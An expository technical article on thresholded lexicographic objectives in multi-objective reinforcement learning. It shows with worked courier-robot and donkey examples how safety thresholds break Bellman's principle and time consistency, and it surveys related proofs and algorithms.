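# Time inconsistency and the failure of Bellman's principle under thresholded lexicographic objectives

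## Thresholded lexicographic objectives and Bellman's principle

A thresholded lexicographic objective ranks plans by several goals in order of importance. Every goal except the last has a threshold, a level that counts as good enough. The comparison of two plans starts with the most important goal and treats all values that meet its threshold as equal. The next goal matters only if the plans tie on this one. An example is "Keep the expected number of collisions at or below 0.2 per trip, then deliver as many parcels as possible." The ordering is called lexicographic because it works like a dictionary's, where the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters agree.

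Richard Bellman's principle of optimality, proposed in the early 1950s, is that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from wherever the first steps have led. Most methods of planning over time rely on it, as do many methods of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns what to do from numerical rewards. The principle holds when the agent maximises the expected total for a single goal, but it can fail when goals have thresholds. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) attribute the lack of guarantees for existing learning methods to this failure.

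The usual alternative is to combine all the goals into one number by giving each a weight. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe how an engineer typically sets penalties and bonuses, runs the agent and adjusts the numbers until its behaviour seems acceptable, having seen only a few of the possible trade-offs. Weights are hardest to choose when the goals, such as money, time and carbon emissions, have no common unit. A threshold is easier to state, and people often phrase safety requirements that way already. Thresholds also allow trade-offs that a strict lexicographic order, the same ranking without thresholds, rules out. Under a strict order, the smallest extra risk outweighs any saving, which Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*,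 consider too rigid. Thresholded rules remain in use. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) includes one for agents that have to follow norms, but notes that the choice of threshold may be somewhat arbitrary.

### A decision process with two goals

The standard model for decisions over time is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. When there are several goals, each step yields a list of rewards, one per goal, and Hayes and colleagues call the model a multi-objective Markov decision process.

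This section uses an invented example in which a courier robot starts at a depot and can take one of four routes into town. Its first goal is safety, with a reward of −1 for each collision. Its second goal is delivery, with a reward of 1 for each parcel delivered. The routes differ in risk, the parcels the robot can drop off along the way, and the district where it ends up.

| Route from the depot | Chance of a collision | Parcels on the way | Next state |
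|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 0 | 2 | Suburb |
| Side street | 0.1 | 0 | Market (probability 0.75) or suburb (0.25) |
| Main road | 0.3 | 1 | Market |
| Tram line | 0.4 | 4 | Market |

In the market, the robot can deliver 8 parcels door to door or leave 5 in a set of lockers. In the suburb, the same two actions deliver 4 and 2 parcels. Neither action carries any risk, and the run ends after either one. If the robot has a collision, it loses its safety reward but still ends up in the same place.

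A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy chooses them based only on the current state, such as "side street at the depot, door to door in both districts". The robot has 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 deterministic stationary policies. A history-dependent policy may also use what happened earlier, such as "door to door, unless there was a collision on the way". Grand-Clément (2026) notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that a history-dependent policy may require a record of everything that has happened, which makes it hard to store and deploy.

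The total reward of a run is the sum of its rewards, separately for each goal. In processes that go on for ever the sum may be infinite, so the usual practice is to multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. The robot's run has only two steps and needs no discounting. (With γ = 0.9, the parcels from the second step would count for nine tenths.)

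The value of a state under a policy is the expected total reward from that state onwards, which is the average over all possible runs. For the side street followed by door-to-door delivery, the expected number of parcels is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7 and the expected safety reward is −0.1, so the policy's value at the depot is (−0.1, 7). With door-to-door delivery throughout, the values are (0, 6) for the park, (−0.3, 9) for the main road and (−0.4, 12) for the tram line.

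### The thresholded order

Every step up in parcels here costs some safety, so the pairs alone do not settle which route is best. The thresholded order settles it. Suppose there are K goals, in order of importance, and thresholds τ₁, τ₂ and so on for all of them but the last. For a list of values u, let cᵢ(u) be the smaller of uᵢ and τᵢ if goal i has a threshold, and uᵢ itself if i is the last goal. Then, in a form equivalent to the definition by Tercan and Prabhu:

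u beats v if there is a goal i with cᵢ(u) > cᵢ(v), and cⱼ(u) ≥ cⱼ(v) for every more important goal j.

The comparison caps each value at its threshold, then ranks u and v by the first objective on which their capped values differ. If the capped values are all the same, u and v are equally good.

Let the robot's safety threshold be −0.2. Three comparisons show how the order behaves above the threshold, across it and below it.

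- Side street (−0.1, 7) against park (0, 6). Both safety values lie above −0.2, so both become −0.2 and the routes tie on safety. The side street wins on parcels, 7 to 6. Under a strict lexicographic order the park would have won.
- Main road (−0.3, 9) against park (0, 6). The park's safety value becomes −0.2, while the main road's stays at −0.3. The park wins, and the three extra parcels count for nothing.
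- Main road (−0.3, 9) against tram line (−0.4, 12). Both miss the threshold, so the cut-off changes neither value. The main road wins because −0.3 is greater than −0.4.

A goal that falls short of its threshold keeps its full priority, so an agent that cannot meet the threshold has to come as close as it can before the task can affect its choice.

With the threshold at −0.2, the side street with door-to-door delivery is the best of the robot's policies. The answer moves with the threshold: 0 selects the park, −0.3 the main road and −0.4 the tram line. This is the practical side of the worry about arbitrary thresholds, since the whole compromise between safety and parcels sits in one number that somebody has to choose. (A related family of objectives replaces the fixed level with slack, an allowed loss measured from the best attainable value.)

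A policy is satisfying if it meets the thresholds from the starting state. For the robot, any policy that begins with the park or the side street is satisfying, including the poor ones that fill lockers. Tercan and Prabhu call a policy optimal only if it is at least as good as every other policy, in the thresholded order, from every state. With a single goal, the Bellman equation guarantees that such a policy exists, but with thresholded goals its existence is not obvious.

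### The Bellman equation and what follows from it

Without the safety objective, the robot's task is only to maximize its expected parcel total. One could compute this total for every policy and take the largest, but Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, observed that this soon becomes unworkable. With four actions at each of ten steps, there are more than a million sequences of actions, even before accounting for chance. Bellman's solution was to determine what to do in the current state at each stage, instead of seeking the complete sequence. He then stated the principle of optimality, which says that whatever the first state and the first decisions, "the remaining decisions must constitute an optimal policy" for the state that results from them.

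In modern notation the principle becomes the Bellman equation. Write V(s) for the best attainable value from state s, r(s, a) for the expected immediate reward of action a in that state, and P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that the next state is s′. Then

V(s) = maxₐ ( r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ).

The best value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted average of the best values of the possible next states. For the robot, we compute these values backwards with γ = 1. The best values of the market and the suburb are 8 and 4. At the depot, the park gives 2 + 4 = 6, the side street 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7, the main road 1 + 8 = 9 and the tram line 4 + 8 = 12. The maximum is 12, so a robot with no safety goal takes the tram line.

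Three consequences of this equation are easy to run together, because with one goal they always arrive together.

The Bellman equation reduces a problem about whole plans to a series of problems about single actions. If the process has no last step to work back from, one can start with any guess for V, substitute it into the right-hand side, use the result as the next guess, and repeat. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the only solution. Grand-Clément proves this for every discounted process with finitely many states and actions. With γ = 0.9, fifty rounds leave at most about half a per cent of the original error.

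Choosing an action that attains the maximum in each state gives a stationary policy, one that depends only on the current state, and no other policy does better from any starting state. Grand-Clément calls such a policy uniformly optimal, as distinct from an optimal policy, which need only be best from a given start. An optimal policy can contain bad choices in states it never reaches from that start. If the robot's plan leads from the depot to the market, an instruction to fill lockers in the suburb has no effect, but it would be a mistake for a robot that started in the suburb.

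Memory brings no advantage here. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) states this as a standard result. Suppose an agent with any history makes one move and then receives the best value V of the state where it lands. By the Bellman equation, the move and that value together cannot be worth more than V of the state it left. The same bound applies to each later move, and after n moves the only part not yet bounded is multiplied by γⁿ, which tends to zero. So no policy can beat V, even if it uses memory. Past rewards don't change this, because they add the same amount to every possible continuation and so don't affect how the continuations rank.

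Suppose the robot plans at the depot, drives to the suburb and plans again there. With a single goal, the new calculation confirms the old plan, because otherwise the old plan could not have been best. For example, a plan that begins with the side street might have the robot fill lockers in the suburb, for 2 parcels when 4 were possible. The robot reaches the suburb with probability 0.25, so correcting that choice raises the expected total at the depot by 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Improving a plan at any state it may reach also improves it at the start.

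### Time consistency

This agreement is called time consistency. A plan is time consistent if it is best now and is still judged best when the same goals, in the same order and with the same thresholds, are applied at a later state. Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*, define it through a series of problems. The decision maker solves the first problem at the outset and obtains decision rules for all later times. At the next step, he solves a new problem with the same criterion over the remaining time. The series is consistent if the original rules stay optimal in every later problem.

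Whether this holds depends partly on what information a plan can use. Carpentier and colleagues give the example of a manager controlling a stock of goods. A single unforeseen disturbance makes a fixed list of orders out of date, because the stock is no longer what the list assumed, but a rule that gives an order for each possible stock level still applies. For an expected sum of costs with no further constraint, the Bellman equation produces such a rule, and the starting point affects how much the best plan costs but not which rule is best.

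Some of the literature treats time consistency and Bellman's principle as the same thing. *A Nash-Type Fictitious Game Framework to Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Control Problems* (2019) quotes the principle and calls the property it describes time consistency. It is still useful to distinguish the consequences of the equation. Time consistency concerns only the states that the plan may reach. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem*, describe it this way, saying that a policy that is optimal at the start is also optimal along the optimal path. A policy that is optimal from every state is also optimal at states off that path. Such a policy is automatically time consistent, because it is optimal from any state it reaches. But a time-consistent policy need not be optimal from every state, and when the objective is not a single expected sum, one property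 may hold without the others.

### A threshold on the average or on each run

So far the safety threshold has applied to values, which are expected totals. This is in effect Tercan and Prabhu's definition. The threshold could instead apply to each run, with every run's total cut off at the threshold before averaging.

The side street's expected safety total is −0.1, which is above the threshold of −0.2, so it passes. When the threshold applies to each run instead, totals above −0.2 are cut off at −0.2. Nine out of ten runs have no collision, so their total of 0 becomes −0.2. The tenth has a collision, and its total stays at −1. The average is 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.28, which is below −0.2. Every run through the park has a total of 0, so the park scores exactly −0.2. The robot therefore takes the side street if the threshold applies to the expected total, but the park if it applies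 to each run.

In general, for a random total X and a threshold τ, the average of min(X, τ) is never greater than min(average of X, τ). A good run cannot make up for a bad one, because the cut-off removes any excess above τ. When the threshold is applied to each run before averaging, a policy therefore meets it only if practically every run does, and such a policy also meets the same threshold on the expected total. A per-run threshold also cannot set a limit of one collision in five trips, because any threshold between −1 and 0 rules out collisions entirely, and at −1 all four routes pass, including the tram line.

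Which criterion fits depends on who bears the outcome and how often. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a company that processes many videos a day, and so cares about average power use and delay, with a patient who undergoes a treatment once and gains nothing from a good average over other patients. Hayes and colleagues describe a commuter whose employer either lets early days make up for late ones or fines each late arrival. The criterion based on average outcomes is called "scalarised expected returns", and the one based on the outcome of each run is called "expected scalarised returns". A policy can do well on the first and badly on the second. In an example from *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), one policy's average total is 50% higher than its rival's in both objectives, yet its utility is zero in every run.

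Mertens and colleagues add that one problem may need several of these views at once. A worker who handles toxic substances can be harmed by a single day's dose, the total over a month, or the average over years, and limiting one does not guard against the others. The choice matters for safety goals because a limit on average collisions may suit the operator of a large fleet but gives little assurance to a person standing in front of a robot.

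### Ordered goals enter dynamic programming

Researchers have studied whether Bellman's recursion needs a single number to maximise for about fifty years. Mitten (1974), in *Preference Order Dynamic Programming*, replaced the numerical objective with preference relations, which rank outcomes as better or worse, and gave sufficient conditions under which the recursion still finds a best sequence of decisions. Conditions of this type centre on monotonicity, which requires that if one continuation is better than another, it remains better when both are preceded by the same first step. Mitten dealt with processes that have a last step. Sobel (1975), in *Ordinal Dynamic Programming*, extended the approach to processes without one, with and without chance, and showed that an optimal policy exists if and only if some stationary policy is optimal. A lexicographic ranking of several goals is one such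 preference order, and Wray and colleagues trace their own work back to Mitten and Sobel through a 1998 learning algorithm that added minimum levels. *Multicriteria Finite Dynamic Programming*, a doctoral thesis from Purdue University, found the conditions that ensure monotonicity fairly restrictive in practice, and proposed letting the preference relation differ from state to state where monotonicity cannot be verified.

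The eight cases below test which consequences of the Bellman equation still hold when objectives are ranked by priority: values can be computed recursively, one stationary policy is best from every state, and replanning agrees with the original plan. Where a threshold or an allowed loss makes one of these fail, the case also gives the extra memory, extra computation or loss in task performance needed to restore it.

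## A strict safety priority, where Bellman's principle survives

Without its safety threshold, the courier robot follows a strict lexicographic order and compares parcels only between plans with exactly the same expected number of collisions. Only the park is free of risk, so the robot takes it. In the suburb both actions are equally safe, so it delivers door to door, and the value at the depot is (0, 6). A robot that starts in the market, or plans again in the suburb, also chooses door-to-door delivery. So one stationary policy is best from every state, as with a single goal.

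*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) proves that this holds for strict lexicographic orders in general, under a condition on discounting. The proof starts from axioms about preferences, which also help to identify what goes wrong when a threshold is added.

### Hausner's theorem and Memorylessness

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 0.1 chance of a collision and a 0.9 chance of six parcels. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out four conditions on how an agent ranks lotteries. The agent must be able to compare any two of them (Completeness), and its rankings must not be circular (Transitivity). Independence requires that an agent that prefers q to r still prefers q when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the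 example of someone who prefers an apple to a banana. That person should also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that gives a banana on heads and the same chocolate on tails.

The fourth condition, Continuity, requires that if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q. An agent that meets all four conditions ranks lotteries by the expected value of a single number, its utility.

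A strict safety priority violates Continuity. Let p be ten parcels delivered safely, q five parcels delivered safely, and r a certain collision. Any mixture of p and r that includes some chance of r is worse than q, and p itself is better than q, so no mixture is exactly as good as q. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that an agent which meets the other three conditions still maximises expected utility, but its utility may be a list of numbers compared lexicographically. The ranking stays the same if one multiplies an entry by a positive number or adds a multiple of a higher-priority entry to a lower-priority one. Adding the parcel entry to the safety entry would change the ranking.

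Hausner's theorem is about single choices. To extend it to sequences of events, Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom they call Memorylessness. Write e·τ for an event e followed by a sequence τ. The axiom requires that putting the same event in front of two lotteries over sequences leaves their ranking unchanged. The only exception is a terminal event, after which nothing matters any more. The four remaining axioms hold if and only if the utility obeys a recursion:

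u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e) u(τ).

Here r(e) is a list of rewards, one per goal, and Γ(e) is a matrix that replaces the discount factor. For a non-terminal event, the diagonal entries are positive and discount each goal separately. The entries above the diagonal are zero, so future parcels do not affect the safety value. Entries below the diagonal may be nonzero, so future safety can affect the value of parcels.

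Independence and Memorylessness together imply Bellman's principle, without Continuity. Suppose the agent could improve its plan for some later state. The same events lead up to the old continuation and the new one, so by Memorylessness the new one is still better when those events are included. The agent reaches that state only with some probability, and the other branches of the plan stay the same, so by Independence the whole plan is better too. A plan that is best at the start therefore cannot be improved at any later state the agent may reach.

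### An infinitely bad outcome

Hausner's theorem does not determine how long the list of utilities has to be. For safety, Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called Safety First, under which some outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. If Continuity holds among the safe lotteries, two numbers are enough. The agent compares the probabilities of staying safe, and if these are equal, it compares the expected utilities given safety.

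An unsafe outcome has utility (−1, 0), and a safe one has 0 in the first place and its ordinary utility in the second. For a non-terminal event e with reward r(e) and multiplier γ(e), the recursion becomes

u₁(e·τ) = u₁(τ)

u₂(e·τ) = (1 + u₁(τ)) r(e) + γ(e) u₂(τ).

The factor 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the rest of the run stays safe. For example, if a continuation is safe with probability 0.9 and then yields a reward of 10, its utility is (−0.1, 9). Adding an event with a reward of 2 before it, without discounting, changes the utility to (−0.1, 0.9 × 2 + 9) = (−0.1, 10.8). The reward of 2 is multiplied by 0.9 because in this model an unsafe event ends the run and cancels what the agent has collected, so the agent keeps the total of 12 only with probability 0.9.

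Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the model with an agent that has four steps to move between neighbouring states. Leaving a green, red or blue state carries a 0.1 probability of an unsafe event, so a run that leaves such states twice stays safe with probability 0.81. Grey states give rewards of various sizes. From the green state, the best policy goes left, away from a high reward on the right, because the left is safer. From the red state, both directions are equally safe, so the policy goes right, where the total reward is larger. For each state and number of remaining steps, the planner needs only the probability of safety and the expected reward, and it can compute both by working backwards.

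### One policy for every starting state, with a gap

Theorem 7, the paper's main result on policies, applies to processes with finitely many states and actions. Let Q*(s, a) be the list of best attainable values after taking action a in state s. A policy is uniformly optimal exactly when it is greedy, meaning that in every state it picks only actions that make this list lexicographically largest.

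The proof takes one goal at a time. Safety alone is an ordinary single-goal problem, so a policy is best for safety from every state exactly when it picks an action that maximises the safety value in every state. The planner deletes all other actions. Any combination of the remaining actions is equally safe, so the safety value is a constant that can be absorbed into the rewards for the next goal. That goal is then also an ordinary single-goal problem, and the argument repeats down the list. Deletion can fail with a threshold because two actions may each be acceptable alone but exceed the limit together.

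Theorem 7 assumes that every diagonal entry of Γ is below 1, which corresponds to a discount factor below 1. But in the safety model u₁(e·τ) = u₁(τ), so the safety entry is exactly 1, a value Shakerinava and colleagues derive when they prove the recursion. The theorem as stated therefore does not cover the safety model in the same paper.

Discounting safety would satisfy the assumption but change the objective. With a discount factor of 0.9, a disaster fifty steps away counts about 0.005 times as much as one now, so the agent would prefer certain disaster in fifty steps to a 1% chance of disaster now.

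The gap does not affect the four-step example, because backward calculation over a fixed number of steps needs no discounting. (The best action may then depend on how many steps remain, so the state has to include that number.) For runs without a fixed end, *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) fills the gap. It proves that a policy maximises the undiscounted probability of never entering a set of bad states if and only if it uses only actions that preserve the best attainable probability. This holds because, from any state where no policy can guarantee safety, every policy has a chance of hitting a bad state within a bounded number of steps. The agent therefore eventually either fails or reaches a state from which it can stay safe for certain.

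This result can replace the discounting assumption for safety in the proof of Theorem 7, and the rest of the proof still holds if the reward goal is still discounted. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove a similar two-stage result in which the second goal is instead the long-run average reward in runs that stay safe.

The repair does not work when the first goal is to reach something. Suppose the courier's first goal is to return to the depot eventually, and at each step it can either wait or drive there without risk. The highest achievable probability of returning is 1 both before and after it waits, so waiting counts as a value-preserving action, and a courier that always waits is greedy at every step but never returns.

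Adding a second goal can leave no best policy, even when the order is strict and there are no thresholds. If each step of waiting earns a reward of 1, with a discount factor of 0.9, then waiting eleven steps before driving is better than waiting ten, waiting twelve is better than eleven, and so on. But waiting forever gives up the first goal.

Shakerinava and colleagues mention that lexicographic objectives are commonly used to put reaching a goal ahead of saving time. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues handle this pair of objectives by deleting the actions that lower the probability of success, reweighting the remaining transitions as if success were certain, and minimising the expected number of steps. This rules out endless loops because their expected length is infinite.

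They tested the method on Frozen Lake, a grid where a robot slips at random and has to avoid holes. In one layout, the strategy returned by Storm, a standard program for analysing such models, had the highest possible probability of reaching the target but took 345 steps on average. The strategy their method found had the same probability and took 34 steps. Over 100 random layouts, Storm's strategy took at least ten times as long as theirs in 69% of cases and at least a thousand times as long in 23%. So even when the model is known exactly, strategies can tie on the first goal, reaching the target, and differ greatly on the second, the number of steps.

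### Which axiom a threshold breaks

Now the first of two goals has a threshold of 5. The four comparisons below are invented, and each pair lists the totals for the two goals.

| Threshold applies to | Situation | Option A | Option B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | Each option alone | (5, 10) | (10, 0) | A |
| Expected total | Each mixed half and half with (0, 0) | (2.5, 5) | (5, 0) | B |
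| Each run | Nothing collected before | (5, 0) | (0, 10) | A |
| Each run | 5 already collected for the first goal | (10, 0) | (5, 10) | B |

The first two rows break Independence. On their own, A and B both meet the threshold, and A wins on the second goal. Mixing each equally with (0, 0) halves its totals, so A drops to 2.5 on the first goal, below the threshold. B stays at the threshold because of its surplus of 5 on that goal, which made no difference before the mixing. Chance moves often produce such mixtures in a decision process. For example, half of the runs may end with nothing before the agent gets to choose between A and B. Haviv's example, discussed later, builds this reversal into a process where the best action depends on the starting point.

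Bowling and colleagues describe how mixing can also move an option across the line in the opposite direction. They consider constrained decision processes, where an agent maximises one expected total subject to a limit on another. In their example, one option meets the limit and the other fails it. When each is mixed with a third outcome, the failing option also comes within the limit, and it then wins because its main reward is larger.

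Bellman's recursion does not require full Independence. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) uses a weaker condition called consistency, under which mixing may turn a preference into a tie but may never reverse it. One of its examples is an agent that ranks risk-free plans by expected reward, places every risky plan below them, and ranks risky plans by risk alone. Two risk-free plans with different rewards become equally good once each is mixed with the same risky outcome. This violates Independence, but an optimal policy with a Bellman-style recursion still exists. A threshold on the expected total violates even consistency, since the table shows a complete reversal.

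Independence holds when the threshold applies to each run before averaging, because mixing two options with the same third lottery then adds the same amount to both averages. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues call such objectives "inner" and those that transform the averages "outer".

A threshold on each run breaks Memorylessness instead. In the third row, A wins because it reaches 5 on the first goal and B adds nothing to that goal. Once the agent has collected 5, both options meet the threshold and B wins on the second goal. The best choice depends on how much the agent has already collected, so the agent has to remember that amount. With that memory, the consistency result applies, so over a finite number of steps some history-dependent policy is best after every history.

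Neither of these comparisons involves chance, so each expected total equals the total of the single run. A threshold on the expected total therefore reverses its ranking in the same way and breaks both axioms.

A goal of reaching a place has a mild form of the same problem. "Visit the depot at least once" amounts to a threshold of one visit on each run, and after the visit the robot can do something else. *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) studies strict orders over goals of reaching or avoiding sets of states, in games against an opponent. It proves that optimal strategies exist and need memory only of which goals the player has already met or violated. For n goals, this is a short checklist, which takes much less memory than a running total of rewards.

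Bellman's principle still holds if no policy can exceed the threshold from any state, because the cut-off then never changes a value and the order is the strict one. The courier's safety total cannot rise above 0, so a threshold of 0 meets this condition. But this threshold allows no collisions, so the courier gives up as many parcels as it would under a strict priority.

### The price of strictness

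Under a strict order, a fifth route with a thousand parcels and a one-in-a-billion chance of a collision would rank below the park route with its six parcels. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that such objectives suit only cases where the goals cannot be traded off, and that these cases may be less common in practice. When every action carries some risk, and hardly any two carry exactly the same risk, the second goal almost never affects the choice.

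Learning from data makes exact ties even rarer. Suppose both actions in the market had a true collision probability of 0.1, and the robot tried each of them 10,000 times. The two observed collision rates would be equal in only about one in a hundred such experiments. In the rest, one action would look slightly safer by chance, and about half the time the robot would fill lockers for 5 parcels instead of delivering 8. A hundred times as much data would make an exact tie about ten times less likely. A learner that requires exact ties would in effect pick at random between equally safe actions.

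The usual remedy is a tolerance, so that the learner treats values within a small distance of the best as tied. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) prove that a value-based method with such a tolerance converges to a lexicographically optimal policy. The method stores a separate estimate for each goal, state and action. In each state it keeps the actions within the tolerance of the best on the first goal, then filters those by the second goal, and so on. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and the usual conditions on exploration and learning rates. It also assumes a discount factor below 1 for each goal, unless every policy is certain to reach an end state.

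The remaining condition is that the tolerance must be positive but smaller than every gap between unequal action values, for every goal and state. Exact ties are excluded because no positive tolerance could be smaller than a gap of zero. Skalse and colleagues call the condition quite strong because the smallest gap is generally unknown before learning. If the tolerance is too large, the method treats a real difference in safety as a tie.

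They also guarantee that, for any positive tolerance, the learned policy in the limit falls short of a lexicographically optimal one by at most the tolerance divided by 1 − γ on each of the two most important goals. With a tolerance of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1. If each collision carries a penalty of 1, a tolerance that looks negligible in any one state could add up to a whole discounted collision over the run. They have no such bound for lower-priority goals.

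A second family of methods adjusts the policy directly. It improves all goals at once but at different speeds, and penalises changes that reduce the policy's performance on a more important goal. Skalse and colleagues prove that these methods keep the convergence guarantees of the single-goal algorithms they build on, up to errors that depend on which policies and values the neural networks can represent. *LPPG-RL* (2025) develops this approach for continuous spaces by searching for policy updates compatible with the higher-priority goals. *LexiSafe* (2026) applies a safety-first order to learning from recorded data, an area it describes as severely understudied.

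A strict order has a practical advantage: nobody has to know in advance what level of safety is attainable. Skalse and colleagues compared their agents with three constrained learning methods in simulated safety tasks, running each algorithm ten times per task. At a busy road intersection, the agents trained by every algorithm collided about as often as an agent acting at random, but the lexicographic agents still increased their reward. They describe this as failing gracefully. It is a mixed result for a safety priority, because an agent that cannot learn to be safe still pursues the task.

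In a grid with unsafe squares and random slips, their value-based agent was the safest but earned no reward. If every path to the goal carries some risk, this could be a strict priority working as intended. It could also be a failure to learn, because two other agents with the same objective earned the highest rewards in that grid and were about as safe as two of the constrained methods.

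## The donkey example of 1998: cutting values off at every step

Ties on the first goal are rare under a strict order, and thresholds are used to create them deliberately. *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998) applied this idea to learning agents and illustrated it with a hungry donkey. Its method cuts off the donkey's food value at the threshold in every state, which makes the value easy to compute but changes the problem being solved.

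### The donkey and the two plates

A donkey stands halfway between two plates of food. If it walks to one, somebody may steal the food from the other, so it stays where it is and starves. Gábor and colleagues call this problem Leibniz's ass, though it is usually called Buridan's ass. As a compromise, they propose that the donkey should lose as few plates as possible while eating at least a critical amount per unit of time. Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005), in *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, later used a version of the problem to test agents that weight their goals.

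The model has twelve states, because the donkey can be in the middle, at the left plate or at the right plate, and each plate can be full or empty. At each step the donkey stays, moves left or moves right. If it stays at a full plate, it eats one unit of food and empties the plate. If it stays at an empty plate, new food may appear there. Food on a plate may be stolen while the donkey is at the other plate, but not while it is in the middle. The donkey gets a food reward of 1 for each unit it eats and a penalty of 1 for each theft.

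Gábor and colleagues replace the averages per unit of time with discounted totals. Eating 0.3 units at every step forever gives a discounted total of 0.3/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.9 a critical amount of 0.3 per step becomes a threshold of 3 on the total. This gives a thresholded lexicographic order on expected totals, with food first and fewer discounted thefts second.

### The capped recursion

For a fixed policy, let D(s) be the expected discounted food total from state s. It obeys the usual recursion:

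D(s) = r(s) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s) D(s′).

The comparison needs only the capped value C(s) = min(τ, D(s)), where τ is the threshold. Substituting the recursion for D gives

C(s) = min( τ, r(s) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s) D(s′) ).

The right-hand side still contains the uncapped D, so this is not yet a recursion for C. Gábor and colleagues put capped values there as well and work with the solution L of

L(s) = min( τ, r(s) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s) L(s′) ).

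(Their formula also caps the discounted average inside the brackets, but that average can never exceed τ anyway.)

L is a lower bound on C. Substituting C into the right-hand side of the last equation gives at most C, since C(s′) is never greater than D(s′). Repeating the substitution can only lower the values further, until they settle at L. So if L(s) = τ, then C(s) = τ and the policy meets the threshold from s. But a policy with L(s) below τ may also meet it. In a version of their paper revised in 2004, Gábor and colleagues say that the approximation may lose the optimal solutions to the original problem. They thank Peter Geibel for pointing out a problem in how the original paper turned the constrained problem into an unconstrained one.

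### A satisfying action that the recursion rejects

Suppose the threshold is 5, there is no discounting, and the agent chooses between two actions. Action A leads to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0 with equal probability. Action B always leads to a state worth 3.

| Action | Value of the next state | Expected total | Score under the capped recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 or 0, equally likely | 5 | 2.5 |
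| B | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Action A meets the threshold on the expected total, and B misses it by 2. But the recursion cuts the value of one state from 10 to 5 before averaging, so A scores (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5, and the agent picks B even though B violates the threshold. The agent would pick B even if it were far worse on the second goal, because neither score reaches 5 and the agent therefore compares the actions only on the first goal.

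The error can be much larger. If A led to a state worth 100 with probability 0.05, and otherwise to a state worth 0, its expected total would still be 5, but its score would be 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. The agent would then prefer a guaranteed 0.3. Li and Czarnecki (2018) warn in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* that policies chosen this way can be arbitrarily bad, even when some policy meets the threshold from every state.

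Because the cut-off is concave, capping before averaging can only lower the score, as it does with a threshold on each run. The recursion does not compute the per-run criterion either, however. Suppose the donkey eats 3 units for certain and a coin flip decides whether it gets 4 more. Its total is 7 or 3, with an average of 5. The order of events changes the score:

- If the donkey eats the 3 units before the flip, the next states are worth 4 and 0. The cap changes neither, and the score is 3 + 2 = 5, which meets the threshold.
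- If the flip comes first, the next states are worth 7 and 3. The cap lowers the 7 to 5, and the score is (5 + 3)/2 = 4, which does not.

The possible totals and their probabilities are the same in both cases. Both plans would meet a threshold on the expected total, and both would fail a threshold on each run, since half the runs end with only 3 units. With non-negative rewards and no discounting, the recursion's score always lies between the scores under these two criteria, and its exact position depends on when the agent learns the outcomes of the chance events.

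### A donkey that never guards its plates

With discounting, the recursion can reject a satisfying policy even when food appears deterministically. The donkey again has a threshold of 3 and a discount factor of 0.9. It starts in the middle with both plates full, and new food always appears when it stays at an empty plate. If it walks to a plate and remains there, it eats at every second step. Its discounted total is 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.74, well above the threshold.

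The recursion gives this policy a score of only 2.7 in the middle. The first step brings no food, and the value of the next state is capped at 3, so the score cannot exceed 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. No policy can therefore meet the threshold from the middle, however much food there is.

This makes the donkey set off at once. Guarding the plates for one step before walking would lower its score from 2.7 to 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.43, and since neither score reaches 3, food keeps full priority. Under the original objective, the donkey could guard the plates for four steps and still have an expected food total of 4.74 × 0.9⁴, or about 3.11. Nothing disappears while it waits, so the delay would cut its expected discounted thefts by about a third. The recursion therefore loses the compromise that the example was meant to describe.

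In general, a state's score can reach τ only if the immediate reward there is at least (1 − γ)τ. This is especially damaging when all the reward comes at the end, as in the maze where Tercan and Prabhu found that a learner could not both reach the exit and avoid bad tiles.

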